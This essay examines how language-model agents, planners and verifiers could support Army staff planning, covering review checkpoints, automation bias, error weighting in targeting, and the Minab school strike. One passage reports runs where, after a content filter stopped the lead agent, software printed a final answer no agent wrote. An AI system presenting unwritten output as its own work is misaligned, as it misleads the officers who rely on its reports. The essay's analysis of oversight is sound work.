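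In a follow-up, the models first wrote a plain list of actions, durations and dependencies, and a conventional program turned the list into PDDL. Accuracy rose from 0.1% to 79.3%, so the models had understood most of the tasks but had failed at writing PDDL. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) cites related evidence that models reason less well when they must use strict output formats.

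A planner adds less when the model can already solve the problem. On PlanBench, a planner made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5.4 did much better with one, solving every task in three of the four sets.

Changes during execution are harder. When events such as an extra task or a changed limit arrived after a plan had started, the CP-SAT method produced correct plans only 46.1% of the time. The models had to rewrite the whole description after each event, and many introduced new mistakes. When the software locked the completed and running actions and let the model change only what the event affected, accuracy rose to 84.5%. This favors entering each of the brigade's fragmentary orders as a small change to the existing description, as with other long documents that agents maintain.

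### A model proposes and a program checks

In the other common design, the model writes the plan itself, and a program called a verifier checks it against the rules and lists every violation. The model revises and resubmits the plan until no violations remain. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues made the best-known case for combining language models with external planners and checkers. They argued that the models cannot plan reliably by themselves but can help in such a system.

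For the trucks, the model might first send the shells across at 0400 and the missiles at 0420. The verifier reports that the missiles arrive at 0510, ten minutes late. The model swaps the two convoys but sends the wire by the long road. The verifier reports that the wire arrives at 0910. The model changes the wire's route, and the third draft passes.

The checker has to be separate from the model. Chen and colleagues note that models do not reliably improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without outside information. A verifier supplies that information, including which rule the draft broke and by how much.

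How well the loop works still depends on how often the drafts are valid. GPT-5.5's overall rate in *SCHEDBench* is 55.9%. At that rate, three independent drafts give a 91% chance that at least one passes. At 4%, the rate for hard project scheduling, it would take 57 drafts to reach a 90% chance. Real drafts are not independent. The verifier's feedback should make later ones better, but a model may also keep failing on the same problem.

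The loop also has no built-in stopping point when the problem is impossible. With the inspection at 0600, every draft would fail, and the staff could not tell whether the model was doing badly or no valid schedule existed. A solver that searches all the possibilities can prove that no valid schedule exists, which would give the supply officer a firm reason to ask the engineers for ten minutes.

### Two military examples

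*IFPV*, a system from May 2026, combines several agents with a rule-based verifier. One agent proposes routes for an air attack, another estimates each route's chance of success, losses and duration, and a third assigns timed actions to bombers and fighters. The verifier checks the plan and returns any violations to the third agent, which repairs the affected parts. The finished plan then runs in a two-dimensional simulation against an opponent that reacts.

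The full system succeeded in 86% of simulated attacks, compared with 72% for a single model that wrote the plan in one step. Average losses fell from 2.28 aircraft to 1.33. The experiment does not show how much the verifier contributed, because the researchers removed only the other three agents, one at a time. Without the agent that proposes routes, success fell to 65%, below the single model's rate.

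The 86% also came against the weaker, scripted opponent. Against an opponent with a model trained to predict aircraft movements, the system succeeded 61% of the time. Plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best single model in that comparison, succeeded 49% of the time. When a general-purpose language model, GLM-5, controlled the opponent, Gemini's plans for the easier scenario succeeded every time, compared with 48% against the trained opponent. A staff that uses a general-purpose language model as the enemy in its war game could therefore become far too confident in its plan.

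Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, found a smaller effect of the same kind in work from September. They compared simple programs, not language models, that assemble plans by random sampling in 50 invented scenarios. The friendly side won 46 of 50 simulated battles when the enemy side drew one plan, and 41 when the enemy side drew eight and used the best. Their scoring formulas are crude and they did not validate the combat model, so the result is weak evidence about real battles. But it suggests that testing a plan against several enemy reactions is worthwhile, a task Army doctrine has long given the intelligence officer in a war game.

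### What a verifier cannot catch

A verifier compares the plan with its rules and its data, so it will pass any plan that satisfies a wrong description. Three faults in the truck problem would each produce a clean report:

| Fault | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation | The model enters 0500 as the latest time for the missiles to cross instead of to arrive | The program may send the shells first, and the missiles arrive at 0510 |
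| Missing constraint | Nobody enters the inspection from 0600 to 0630 | The empty trucks wait at the bridge, and the wire arrives at 0930 |
| False input | A crossing in the dark takes 30 minutes instead of 20 | The first two loads arrive just in time, and the wire arrives at 0920 |

More checking with the same rules would not catch any of these faults. A second verifier would help with the first two only if somebody wrote its rules independently, working from the original order. If one model writes both the description and the verifier's rules, a misreading of "by 0500" can become a common-cause error, present in both, and the verifier will miss it. Neither verifier would catch the third fault, because it arises from conditions outside the order.

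Some faulty descriptions include a limit but make it optional. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) prompts agents to remove such shortcuts, for example actions that let a plan miss a requirement in exchange for a penalty. If missing the missile deadline only added a penalty to the solver's score, the solver could schedule the missiles to arrive late whenever that shortened the whole schedule.

A limit can also be in the file and have no effect. Vidra and colleagues found that their own software stored a setting describing the scenario but never used it to generate plans. They noticed because changing the setting made no difference at all. The supply section could run the same test by moving the missile deadline to 0440. No valid schedule would then exist, because the missiles cannot arrive before 0450, so a program that still returns the old schedule is not using the deadline.

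The plain list that improved the PDDL results is also one an officer can read. A line such as "Missiles: arrive at units by 0500" is much easier to compare with the division's order than a page of formal conditions and effects.

### Where the remaining error collects

A planning program changes which errors compound. Suppose a brigade's movement table depends on 40 facts and limits from the order and the map, and requires 100 scheduling decisions. If a model gets each of the 140 items right with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the chance of a correct table is the product of two parts:

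| Method | Facts and limits all correct | Schedule obeys them | Correct table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 67% | 37% | 24% |
| Verifier that covers 90 of the 100 decisions | 67% | 90% | 61% |
| Solver | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Solver, with 99.9% accuracy on facts and limits | 96% | 100% | 96% |

The second row assumes that the model repairs every violation the verifier reports. Once a solver handles the schedule, the chance that the table is right no longer depends on how well the model schedules or how many decisions the table contains. A table with 1,000 decisions would have the same 67% chance of being right if it depended on the same 40 facts. In practice, a longer table usually needs more facts, so the chance would still fall, but more slowly.

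The remaining errors are harder to see. When a model schedules badly, two convoys may appear on the bridge at the same time, and an officer can spot the conflict. A solver's table has no conflicts, even when a wrong crossing time has shifted every later entry. Solvers that look for the fastest schedule also tend to leave little slack, so a small factual error can cause a missed deadline.

Because the solver is fast, the staff can find out which facts matter most by changing one uncertain number at a time and running the program again. The wire must arrive within 300 minutes of 0400, and the trip takes 230 minutes of driving, loading and unloading, plus three bridge crossings. The schedule therefore works as long as each crossing takes no more than 23 minutes. The supply officer now knows to time the first convoy over the bridge and, if it takes longer, to warn the engineers waiting for the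 wire.

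## Do briefings, approvals and rehearsals stop errors from carrying forward?

Briefings, approvals and rehearsals stop many errors, but they work best on errors that make one part of a plan contradict another. For a 100-step plan with 99% accuracy at each step, five strong reviews would raise the chance of success from 37% to 83%, while five weak ones would raise it only to 51%. Agents can free up time for these reviews, but they also make several of the reviews seem unnecessary.

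### The checkpoints in doctrine

Army planning already has many checkpoints where someone reviews the work before it goes on. In a confirmation brief, a battalion commander repeats the mission back to the brigade commander right after receiving the order. In a backbrief, the same officer later explains how the battalion will carry out the mission. A target validation board decides whether proposed targets are lawful and serve the commander's objectives.

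| Checkpoint | Error it could reveal at the river | Error it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis brief | Nobody listed the mine-clearing task | A wrong mark on the map behind the slides |
| War game | The infantry have too few missiles when the tanks arrive | Tanks that arrive earlier than the estimate allows |
| Decision brief | The recommendation depends on one criterion | A fault that both courses of action share |
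| Check of annexes against the base order | The bridge opens at 0300 in one and 0330 in the other | A wrong time that appears in both |
| Confirmation brief | A battalion thinks it must seize the village | Problems that appear only in detailed planning |
| Backbrief | Two battalions plan to use the same road | An assumption the battalions accepted as fact |
| Combined arms rehearsal | Tanks and fuel trucks meet on the bridge | A threat the enemy player does not think of |
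| Target validation board | A target is on the list of protected sites | A building that analysts misidentified |

The wrong mark on the road could pass every planning checkpoint, because participants mostly compare staff products with one another. To catch it, somebody would have to bring in new information, such as a scout's report from the road, and talks between intelligence sections are a natural place to do so. The Center for Army Lessons Learned counts a view of the enemy as shared only when subordinate intelligence officers concur with it after deliberate discussion. It found that corps and divisions in the 2024 exercises lacked effective plans for reaching that agreement.

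Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose* describes the confirmation brief as a chance for the senior commander to find gaps in the plan and misunderstandings of it. That works only if the subordinate explains the order from their own understanding. If the battalion's agent writes the brief from the brigade's order, the wording will match the order even if the battalion commander has misread the mission.

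The combined arms rehearsal is the most demanding of these checkpoints. *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose* (Fawley, 2025) describes how the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment runs more than 24 of them a year, always in person. Commanders and staff officers walk through the battle on a terrain model or a map. The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and, when the regiment is defending, moves first. The others then explain who would see the move, what the artillery would fire, which obstacles the enemy would meet and what the ground troops would do. The intelligence officer estimates the losses on both sides, and the next event takes them into account. Fawley judges from experience that a detailed rehearsal can make up for many problems in a rushed order, but gives no count of the errors found.

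Such a rehearsal would probably expose the clash between tanks and fuel trucks at the river, because two officers would have to move onto the bridge at the same time. It would expose the early arrival of the enemy tanks only if the intelligence officer tried the closed road. Under Army guidance, that officer plays the enemy from the template made for the war game, so he or she would probably use the four-hour figure again.

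Army trainers reported in the 1990s and early 2000s that units often skipped rehearsals for lack of time or turned them into briefings in which the enemy did what the plan expected. *Rehearsal Scripts*, an appendix on brigade and battalion rehearsals, warns that subordinate leaders need time to finish their own planning before the rehearsal, so that they can resolve problems they find in the order from higher headquarters.

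Rehearsals also come late, and the Army wants only refinements at that stage because larger changes can confuse units. Suppose the brigade rehearses at hour 34, eight hours before the infantry cross, and learns that the tanks could arrive at 0230. A human staff would need 8.5 hours to redo everything that depends on the enemy estimate.

### How much a review is worth

Suppose a plan has n steps in k equal segments, and the staff reviews each segment before starting the next. With per-step accuracy p, a segment is right with probability s = p^(n/k). If each review finds and fully corrects a share d of the faulty segments, the chance that the whole plan is right is

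[1 − (1 − d)(1 − s)]ᵏ

With 100 steps at 99% accuracy and five segments, each segment of 20 steps has an 18.2% chance of containing an error.

| Faulty segments that each review finds and corrects | Chance that the whole plan is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37% |
| 30% | 51% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 96% |

To reach 90%, each review would have to find and correct about 89% of faulty segments.

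Splitting the plan into segments does not help by itself. One review at the end that fully corrected 80% of faulty plans would leave 87% of plans correct, slightly more than the five separate reviews. But finding every error in 100 steps is harder than finding every error in 20. If reviewers instead have an 80% chance of catching each individual error, 82% of plans end up correct however many reviews there are. Reviewing early makes errors easier to correct because fewer later products have used them.

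The formula also assumes that reviewers never add errors to correct segments. If they added an error to 5% of those segments, the 83% would fall to 67%. A commander who insists on changing something at every briefing could therefore undo much of the benefit.

### When a review resets the error

The reviewer has to see the sources as well as the summary. A commander who reads on a slide that the tanks will arrive at 0400 can ask whether that is plausible, but cannot tell from the slide that the time depends on one mark on a map. GPT-4o had a similar problem when it had to find planted errors in company reports without seeing the original filings.

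Wang and colleagues recorded which kinds of control could have seen and reached the error in each of their 95 failed agent runs. An independent reviewer reading the evidence the agents had left unused could have done so in 74% of the runs. In 44 runs, a checker had approved something wrong. In 16 of those, the original fault was an invented fact, so the checker needed the source. In six, a faulty handoff had garbled the task, so the checker needed the original question. A military staff could have this last problem if it gives its reviewer the agent's restated mission but not the division's order.

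A language model made these judgments from the logs, and nobody has rerun the agents with such a reviewer in place, so 74% is a rough estimate of what a reviewer could reach. A simple text search, which did not depend on the model's judgment, found that in 25 of the 58 runs in one collection, a content filter had stopped the lead agent and the surrounding software had then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A reviewer who saw only that answer could not have known that no agent wrote it.

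The reviewer also has to be independent of the author. Copies of one model can miss the same errors, and THERP's dependence rule allows for a similar problem when human checkers rely on a colleague. It can help if an intelligence officer estimates the tanks' arrival from the map and the reports before opening the agent's draft, and then compares the two. Otherwise the officer may only ask whether the draft's four hours sounds reasonable.

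Finally, the staff has to correct the product in which the error began. Suppose the commander says "plan for 0230" and the staff changes only the war game. The map still shows a closed road, and the next product that uses it will repeat the mistake. Many of the new plans from the failed agents had the same flaw.

A weakness in any of these areas limits the whole review. Suppose a reviewer has the relevant source for 80% of faulty segments, notices the fault in 80% of those, and gets 80% of the noticed faults corrected at their origin. The review then corrects only 51% of faulty segments at their origin, and the plan in the example would be right 63% of the time.

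### Why omissions are hard to see

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than false statements, because there is no sentence to doubt. To notice that a brief never mentions mine clearing, an officer has to remember that the crossing requires it. An agent's brief also tends to have fewer visible gaps than one from a rushed staff, and headings such as "Risk" and "Assumptions" suggest that it covers those subjects. Omissions were also the most common recorded failure of the models in MA-Bench, so a reviewer who looks only for false statements would miss many of the errors. Unstated assumptions are a related danger, and Army planners learn that these can do more harm than a stated assumption that proves wrong, because nobody thinks to test them.

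The most practical remedy is a second list. Before reading the brief, an officer goes through the division's order and writes down the tasks it requires. Suppose the agent lists 40 tasks, the officer lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. Together they have found 46. The overlap also gives an estimate of how many tasks there are in all:

40 × 30 / 24 = 50

About four tasks are therefore probably missing from both lists. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The method assumes the lists are independent, so if the agent and the officer both tend to overlook unstated tasks, the true number is higher.

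### How people respond to AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. It can lead people to accept a wrong recommendation or to overlook something because the system did not flag it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested whether 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point would accept wrong recommendations. In the May 2025 experiment, the cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

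| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of trials analyzed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of trials analyzed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful for judging a reviewer because it leaves out trials in which the AI was right. The public's practice scores were barely better than chance, so they had more reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they could not establish whether military training caused it.

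Kahn and colleagues caution that people in the last row may have kept their first answers because they were confident in them, not because they strongly distrusted AI. The figure is also probably inflated. The researchers describe counting only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the analysis includes 516 of the cadets' easier trials, and the experiment's design should have produced only about 524 of those with AI advice of any kind. In many of the trials counted as rejections of correct advice, the cadet may already have been right.

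The results are encouraging for quick identification tasks, where a person can check the advice against a picture. They are less informative about staff work, because the cadets answered before they saw any advice, whereas an officer reviewing an agent's brief usually sees the agent's answer first. The experiment also could not test omissions, since the cadets could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation.

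An AI system's reputation could matter more as agents improve. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. If an agent's error rate halves, but its reviewers come to trust it and catch 60% of its errors instead of 80%, as many errors get through as before.

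Distrusting an automated system can also do harm. According to the same paper, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

### Does faster drafting leave more time for review?

Advocates of agents expect staffs to spend the time they save on judgment. Weist and Kepley make this case in *Enhancing Mission Analysis*, arguing that faster drafting allows more iterations and deeper analysis and leaves the staff less tired. They also present the opposing view that staffs may accept polished text uncritically, junior officers may lose their skills, and a coherent brief can hide trade-offs that people would have discovered by arguing. They answer that human validation and training in how to instruct agents will control these risks.

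Their experiment did not test that answer. The fourteen students spent half an hour rehearsing their brief, but the two hours reported for the pair with agents include no separate time for checking the products. An hour of review would still have left the pair about two hours ahead, so there is time for validation. A headquarters might not use it that way, because a commander under pressure could just as easily issue the order sooner.

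Discussion is easy to undervalue because nobody schedules it as a review. If officers talking through their work catch half of the faulty segments, and formal reviews catch 60% of the rest, together they catch 80%, which gives the 83% chance of success in the earlier example. If agents write the products and the discussion disappears, the chance drops to 69%, even though every formal briefing still takes place. The critics are right that shorter planning can remove a safeguard, but a staff can restore it by arguing over the agent's draft before anyone briefs it.

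### The checkpoints a staff is most likely to skip

The war game is probably the most tempting checkpoint to skip. It takes three hours and 45 staff-hours in the brigade's timetable, and its visible result is a synchronization matrix, which an agent can write without playing the game. The matrix would look finished even though nobody had tried to defeat the plan. In the example with five reviews that each catch 80% of errors, skipping one would lower the chance of success from 83% to 71%, and skipping two would lower it to 60%.

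The discussion at the mission analysis brief may also be lost, because a commander can approve a clear written brief without calling the staff together. The error about the road would take the least work to correct at this stage. Backbriefs may become a formality if agents write the slides and battalion commanders read them aloud. The commander can guard against this by asking questions the slides do not answer, such as what the battalion will do if the bridge opens an hour late.

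Software can do much of the checking of annexes against the base order with less risk, since comparing times and unit names needs little judgment. An officer still has to look for conflicts between entries that are individually correct.

Target validation boards are harder to skip, but agents can overload them. A board that meets for four hours has 2.4 minutes per target if it considers 100 targets, but only 48 seconds if agents raise the number to 300. Neither is enough time to repeat an analyst's ten-minute check, so the board depends on someone having done it before the meeting.

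## Which errors matter most?

The errors that matter most are those likely to pass review and cause serious, irreversible harm. In staff work, these are mostly errors in a few judgments about where the enemy is and what the force is allowed to attack. An agent's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it makes these judgments, because they are a tiny share of everything it gets right or wrong.

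### Two plans with the same accuracy

Suppose two agents each write a plan for the river crossing, and each gets four of its plan's 200 determinations wrong. The first agent misnumbers two paragraphs and rounds two fuel figures incorrectly. The second makes three similar errors and draws the restricted-fire area, where artillery may fire only within stated limits, a kilometer too far east, so that half the village lies outside it. Both plans are 98% accurate, but the first needs only proofreading, while the second could lead the brigade to kill villagers whom the division has ordered it not to shell.

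Expected loss captures this difference. It is the sum, over all the determinations, of the probability of an error multiplied by its consequence:

L = Σ pᵢ × cᵢ

Here pᵢ is the chance that determination i is still wrong when units act on it, and cᵢ is the average loss if it is. The next table shows the calculation for a plan like the two above, using invented probabilities and weights. A loss of 1 equals the loss from one formatting slip.

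| Type of determination | Number | Chance of error in each | Weight | Expected errors | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting and numbering | 120 | 2.5% | 1 | 3.00 | 3 |
| Rounded supply figures | 60 | 1.5% | 5 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| Timings and unit assignments | 18 | 0.5% | 200 | 0.09 | 18 |
| Limits on fire near the village | 2 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 0.01 | 50 |
| Total | 200 | | | 4.00 | 75.5 |

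The two limits on fire account for one in 400 expected errors but two thirds of the expected loss. Halving the error rate on them would cut expected loss by a third and hardly change accuracy. Eliminating formatting errors would raise accuracy from 98% to 99.5% but cut expected loss by only 4%.

The ranking depends on the weights, which nobody can measure precisely, but a staff can find out how precise they need to be. The limits on fire stay at the top of this table as long as their weight is above 1,800. Officers who disagree about whether that weight should be 3,000 or 30,000 would still check the same two entries first.

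### What makes an error costly

Reversibility is the most important factor in judging how much an error matters. The main reason to weight an error heavily is harm to civilians or friendly troops, which is nearly always irreversible.

An error also does more harm when other planning products depend on it, so a wrong mark on the brigade's map is worse than a wrong fuel figure for a crossing site that the commander has rejected.

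An error is more likely to do harm when there is less time to notice it before the plan is carried out. If somebody has a 5% chance of noticing a given error in each hour, an error made 40 hours before the crossing has a 13% chance of going unnoticed until the crossing begins. An error made ten minutes before an artillery strike has a 99% chance of going unnoticed until the guns fire. If both kinds of error are equally common to begin with, the second kind is carried out almost eight times as often. Faster software can shorten the time available to notice errors. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven condenses hours or days of strike planning into minutes.

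### Where the weight falls in targeting

Errors in three judgments in the targeting cycle account for most of the potential harm to civilians. Identification establishes what an object is and whether it is a lawful target. The no-strike list records places that forces must not attack, such as schools and hospitals. Collateral damage estimation predicts how a particular weapon would affect civilians and protected buildings near the target.

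Positive identification, collateral damage estimation and no-strike lists depend on each other as safeguards. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which a newer edition has replaced, specifies that positive identification is not mainly the job of the analyst who estimates collateral damage. That analyst could correctly calculate the danger to houses around a supposed barracks without checking whether the barracks is actually a school. The instruction also requires commands to keep their no-strike lists in one national database, and it makes the Defense Intelligence Agency responsible for data on educational sites. If all three safeguards rely on the same old record, one wrong label can cause them all to fail to protect a school.

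On February 28, 2026, US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, during morning lessons. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, Defense Intelligence Agency data still listed the building as part of a military installation, and officers at US Central Command reportedly created the target coordinates from that data without checking it against current imagery. More than 150 people died, 123 of them children, according to Vedomosti (2026), a Russian newspaper summarizing a Bloomberg report. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

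Misidentifying the school would barely lower an overall accuracy figure. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by March 11, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If the school had been the only one misidentified, 99.98% of the targets would have been identified correctly.

The role of AI is less clear. Semafor's sources blamed people in March. The New York Times (2026) reported the same month that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data tools had caused the mistake, and that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. In September, Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal review cited outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite imagery and excessive trust in AI. Semafor's and Bloomberg's explanations are compatible, since trusting a system too much is a human error. According to Just Security, the wrong label came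 from an old record, so an agent that relied on that record would have repeated the label even if it did everything else accurately.

The public has had to rely largely on leaks and secondhand summaries for all this. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were still asking for the findings in July.

### Established ways to rank errors

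Engineers rank possible failures with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military first set out in a 1949 procedure. A team lists how each step of a process could fail, what would cause the failure and what would happen next. In the most common version, the team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number.

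The list is the most useful part because it makes a staff trace each error into the products that come after it. The multiplication is much weaker. Suppose the brigade scores a misplaced restricted-fire area 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 3 for detection, which gives 60. A rounding slip scored 2, 8 and 4 gets 64, so it takes priority. The scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily five times worse, and in the table of expected losses the ratio was a thousand. In 2019, American and German car makers replaced the multiplied score in their joint handbook with tables that put severity first.

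The US armed forces also have their own method, the Joint Risk Analysis Methodology, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff publish as manual CJCSM 3105.01. Staffs frame the problem, rate the probability and consequence of a harmful event on scales with a few levels, and combine the ratings into an overall level of risk. The commander then decides whether to accept, avoid, reduce or transfer the risk. Unlike a sum of expected losses, this method makes clear who has accepted which risk.

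Charts that combine such levels, known as risk matrices, can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Eight to Late (2009), a blog on project management and risk, explains a theorem by the risk analyst Tony Cox that shows this. Suppose a matrix divides probability and loss, each on a scale of 0 to 100, into thirds. It rates the middle cell as medium and anything in the lowest third of either scale as low. A 35% chance of losing 35 points then counts as medium, with an expected loss of about 12 points, while a 30% chance of losing 95 points counts as low, although its expected loss is more than 28.

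Cox found that a risk matrix is more likely to rank risks wrongly when frequent problems tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is usual in staff work. The most serious targeting errors would all fall into the lowest probability band. If that band covered 0–20%, the matrix would treat an error rate of one in 100 the same as one in 10,000, although the first means a hundred times as many wrong targets.

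Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) also reports the consultant Douglas Hubbard's objection that many official standards endorse scoring methods even though the scores and weights are highly subjective. A weight of 5,000 for shelling a village is also highly subjective. Explicit probabilities and losses are still better than scores for setting priorities, because a staff can compare the probabilities with its records and vary the losses to see whether the ranking changes.

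### Consequences that nobody foresaw

The best argument against weighting errors by severity is that staffs often cannot tell in advance which ones will be serious. Before the rocket battalion in Iraq and Syria began assessing every strike, its default elevation setting would probably have looked like a technical detail. A building's label in a database also looks like a clerical detail until someone derives coordinates from it. If reviewers check only the entries they already consider dangerous, they may never learn that they misjudged one of the others.

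Small errors can also add up to a large one. In the supply section's plan for twelve trucks, the missiles arrive at 0450, ten minutes before their deadline. If the driving time, the crossing time and the unloading time are each four minutes too short, any one of these errors alone is harmless, but together they make the missiles two minutes late. The formula for expected loss leaves this out when it gives each error a fixed weight, because the harm from one error depends on the others.

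These are good reasons to correct the ranking as evidence comes in, but not to replace it with the worse ranking of giving every error the same weight. The staff can treat all the times that share one margin as a single item and assign a weight to the chance that their total error exceeds ten minutes. It can also set aside time to check a random sample of the low-weight entries. If officers check 20 of the 180 low-weight entries in every plan, a mistake that recurs in the same entry has an 11% chance of being sampled in each plan and a 69% chance of being sampled at least once in ten plans.

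### Where to spend the checking

Checks can be compared by how much loss they prevent per minute. A check that catches a share d of the errors and takes t minutes prevents an expected loss of d × p × c / t per minute. Suppose an officer needs 20 minutes to compare the two limits on fire with the division's order and an hour to proofread the 120 formatting entries, and catches 90% of the errors in both. The first check prevents 2.25 units of loss per minute and the second 0.045, a fiftieth as much.

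In targeting, the age of the intelligence is an easy way to tell where p is high. Suppose 200 of 5,500 targets rest on records that are years old, and each of these has a 2% chance of being wrong, compared with 0.02% for the rest. The old records then contain four of about five expected errors. At ten minutes per target, an analyst could recheck them in 33 hours, while the other 5,300 would take almost 900. Such a check might have caught the error at Minab. Semafor reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with only the old information had little reason to doubt that the area was military. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials had received repeated warnings to recheck the outdated intelligence.

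*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 Pentagon program that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the program's policies would almost certainly have reduced harm to noncombatants over the past year. Nobody can test that claim directly, but the program put extra work into the step where expected loss is likely to be highest.

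### A separate reliability target for each step

If a staff tolerates the same expected loss b from every determination, the acceptable error rate for each one is b / c. With b = 0.5 and the weights c in the table, that rate is 1 in 10,000 for limits on fire, 1 in 400 for timings and 1 in 2 for formatting. A real headquarters would want fewer formatting errors than that, but it would have no reason to demand 99.99% accuracy in formatting.

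Some harms, such as destroying a school, should not be added into a total with fuel and time, because no saving in either makes up for them. The law of war also requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets. For these harms, a commander can set a limit on the probability that they occur. To keep the chance of hitting any protected site below 10% over the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign, the error rate would have to be about one in 130,000 per target.

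Nobody could confirm such a rate by testing the whole process. When a test of n cases produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), so the test would need 390,000 cases without an error. Testing separate checks is more manageable. If one proposed target in 130 is a protected site, two independent checks that each miss one in 32 of these errors would meet the ceiling. Evaluators could show that a check is this good by planting 96 such errors and confirming that it catches them all. They would need about 3,000 planted errors to show that the two checks do not miss the same ones, unless the checks draw on clearly separate sources, such as a database and this week's imagery.

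### Reporting severe errors apart from averages

An evaluation should list severe errors separately, with the number of chances the agent had to make them, because even a weighted average can hide them. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues define a critically detrimental move in MA-Bench as one that partial credit "must not offset", but such a move lowers their weighted score by an average of only 0.0125, and meeting one critically important requirement makes up for it. The collateral damage instruction handles this better by giving a target with several aimpoints the overall rating of its worst one.

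Severe errors are also the hardest to grade. MA-Bench's automated judge agreed with the majority of human planners much more on slightly important items (kappa 0.83) than on critically detrimental ones (kappa 0.21), partly because the scoring of wrong moves was confusing. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that the planners also agreed less with one another on wrong moves. An evaluator with limited expert time should therefore have several people grade the possible severe errors and leave the routine items to software.
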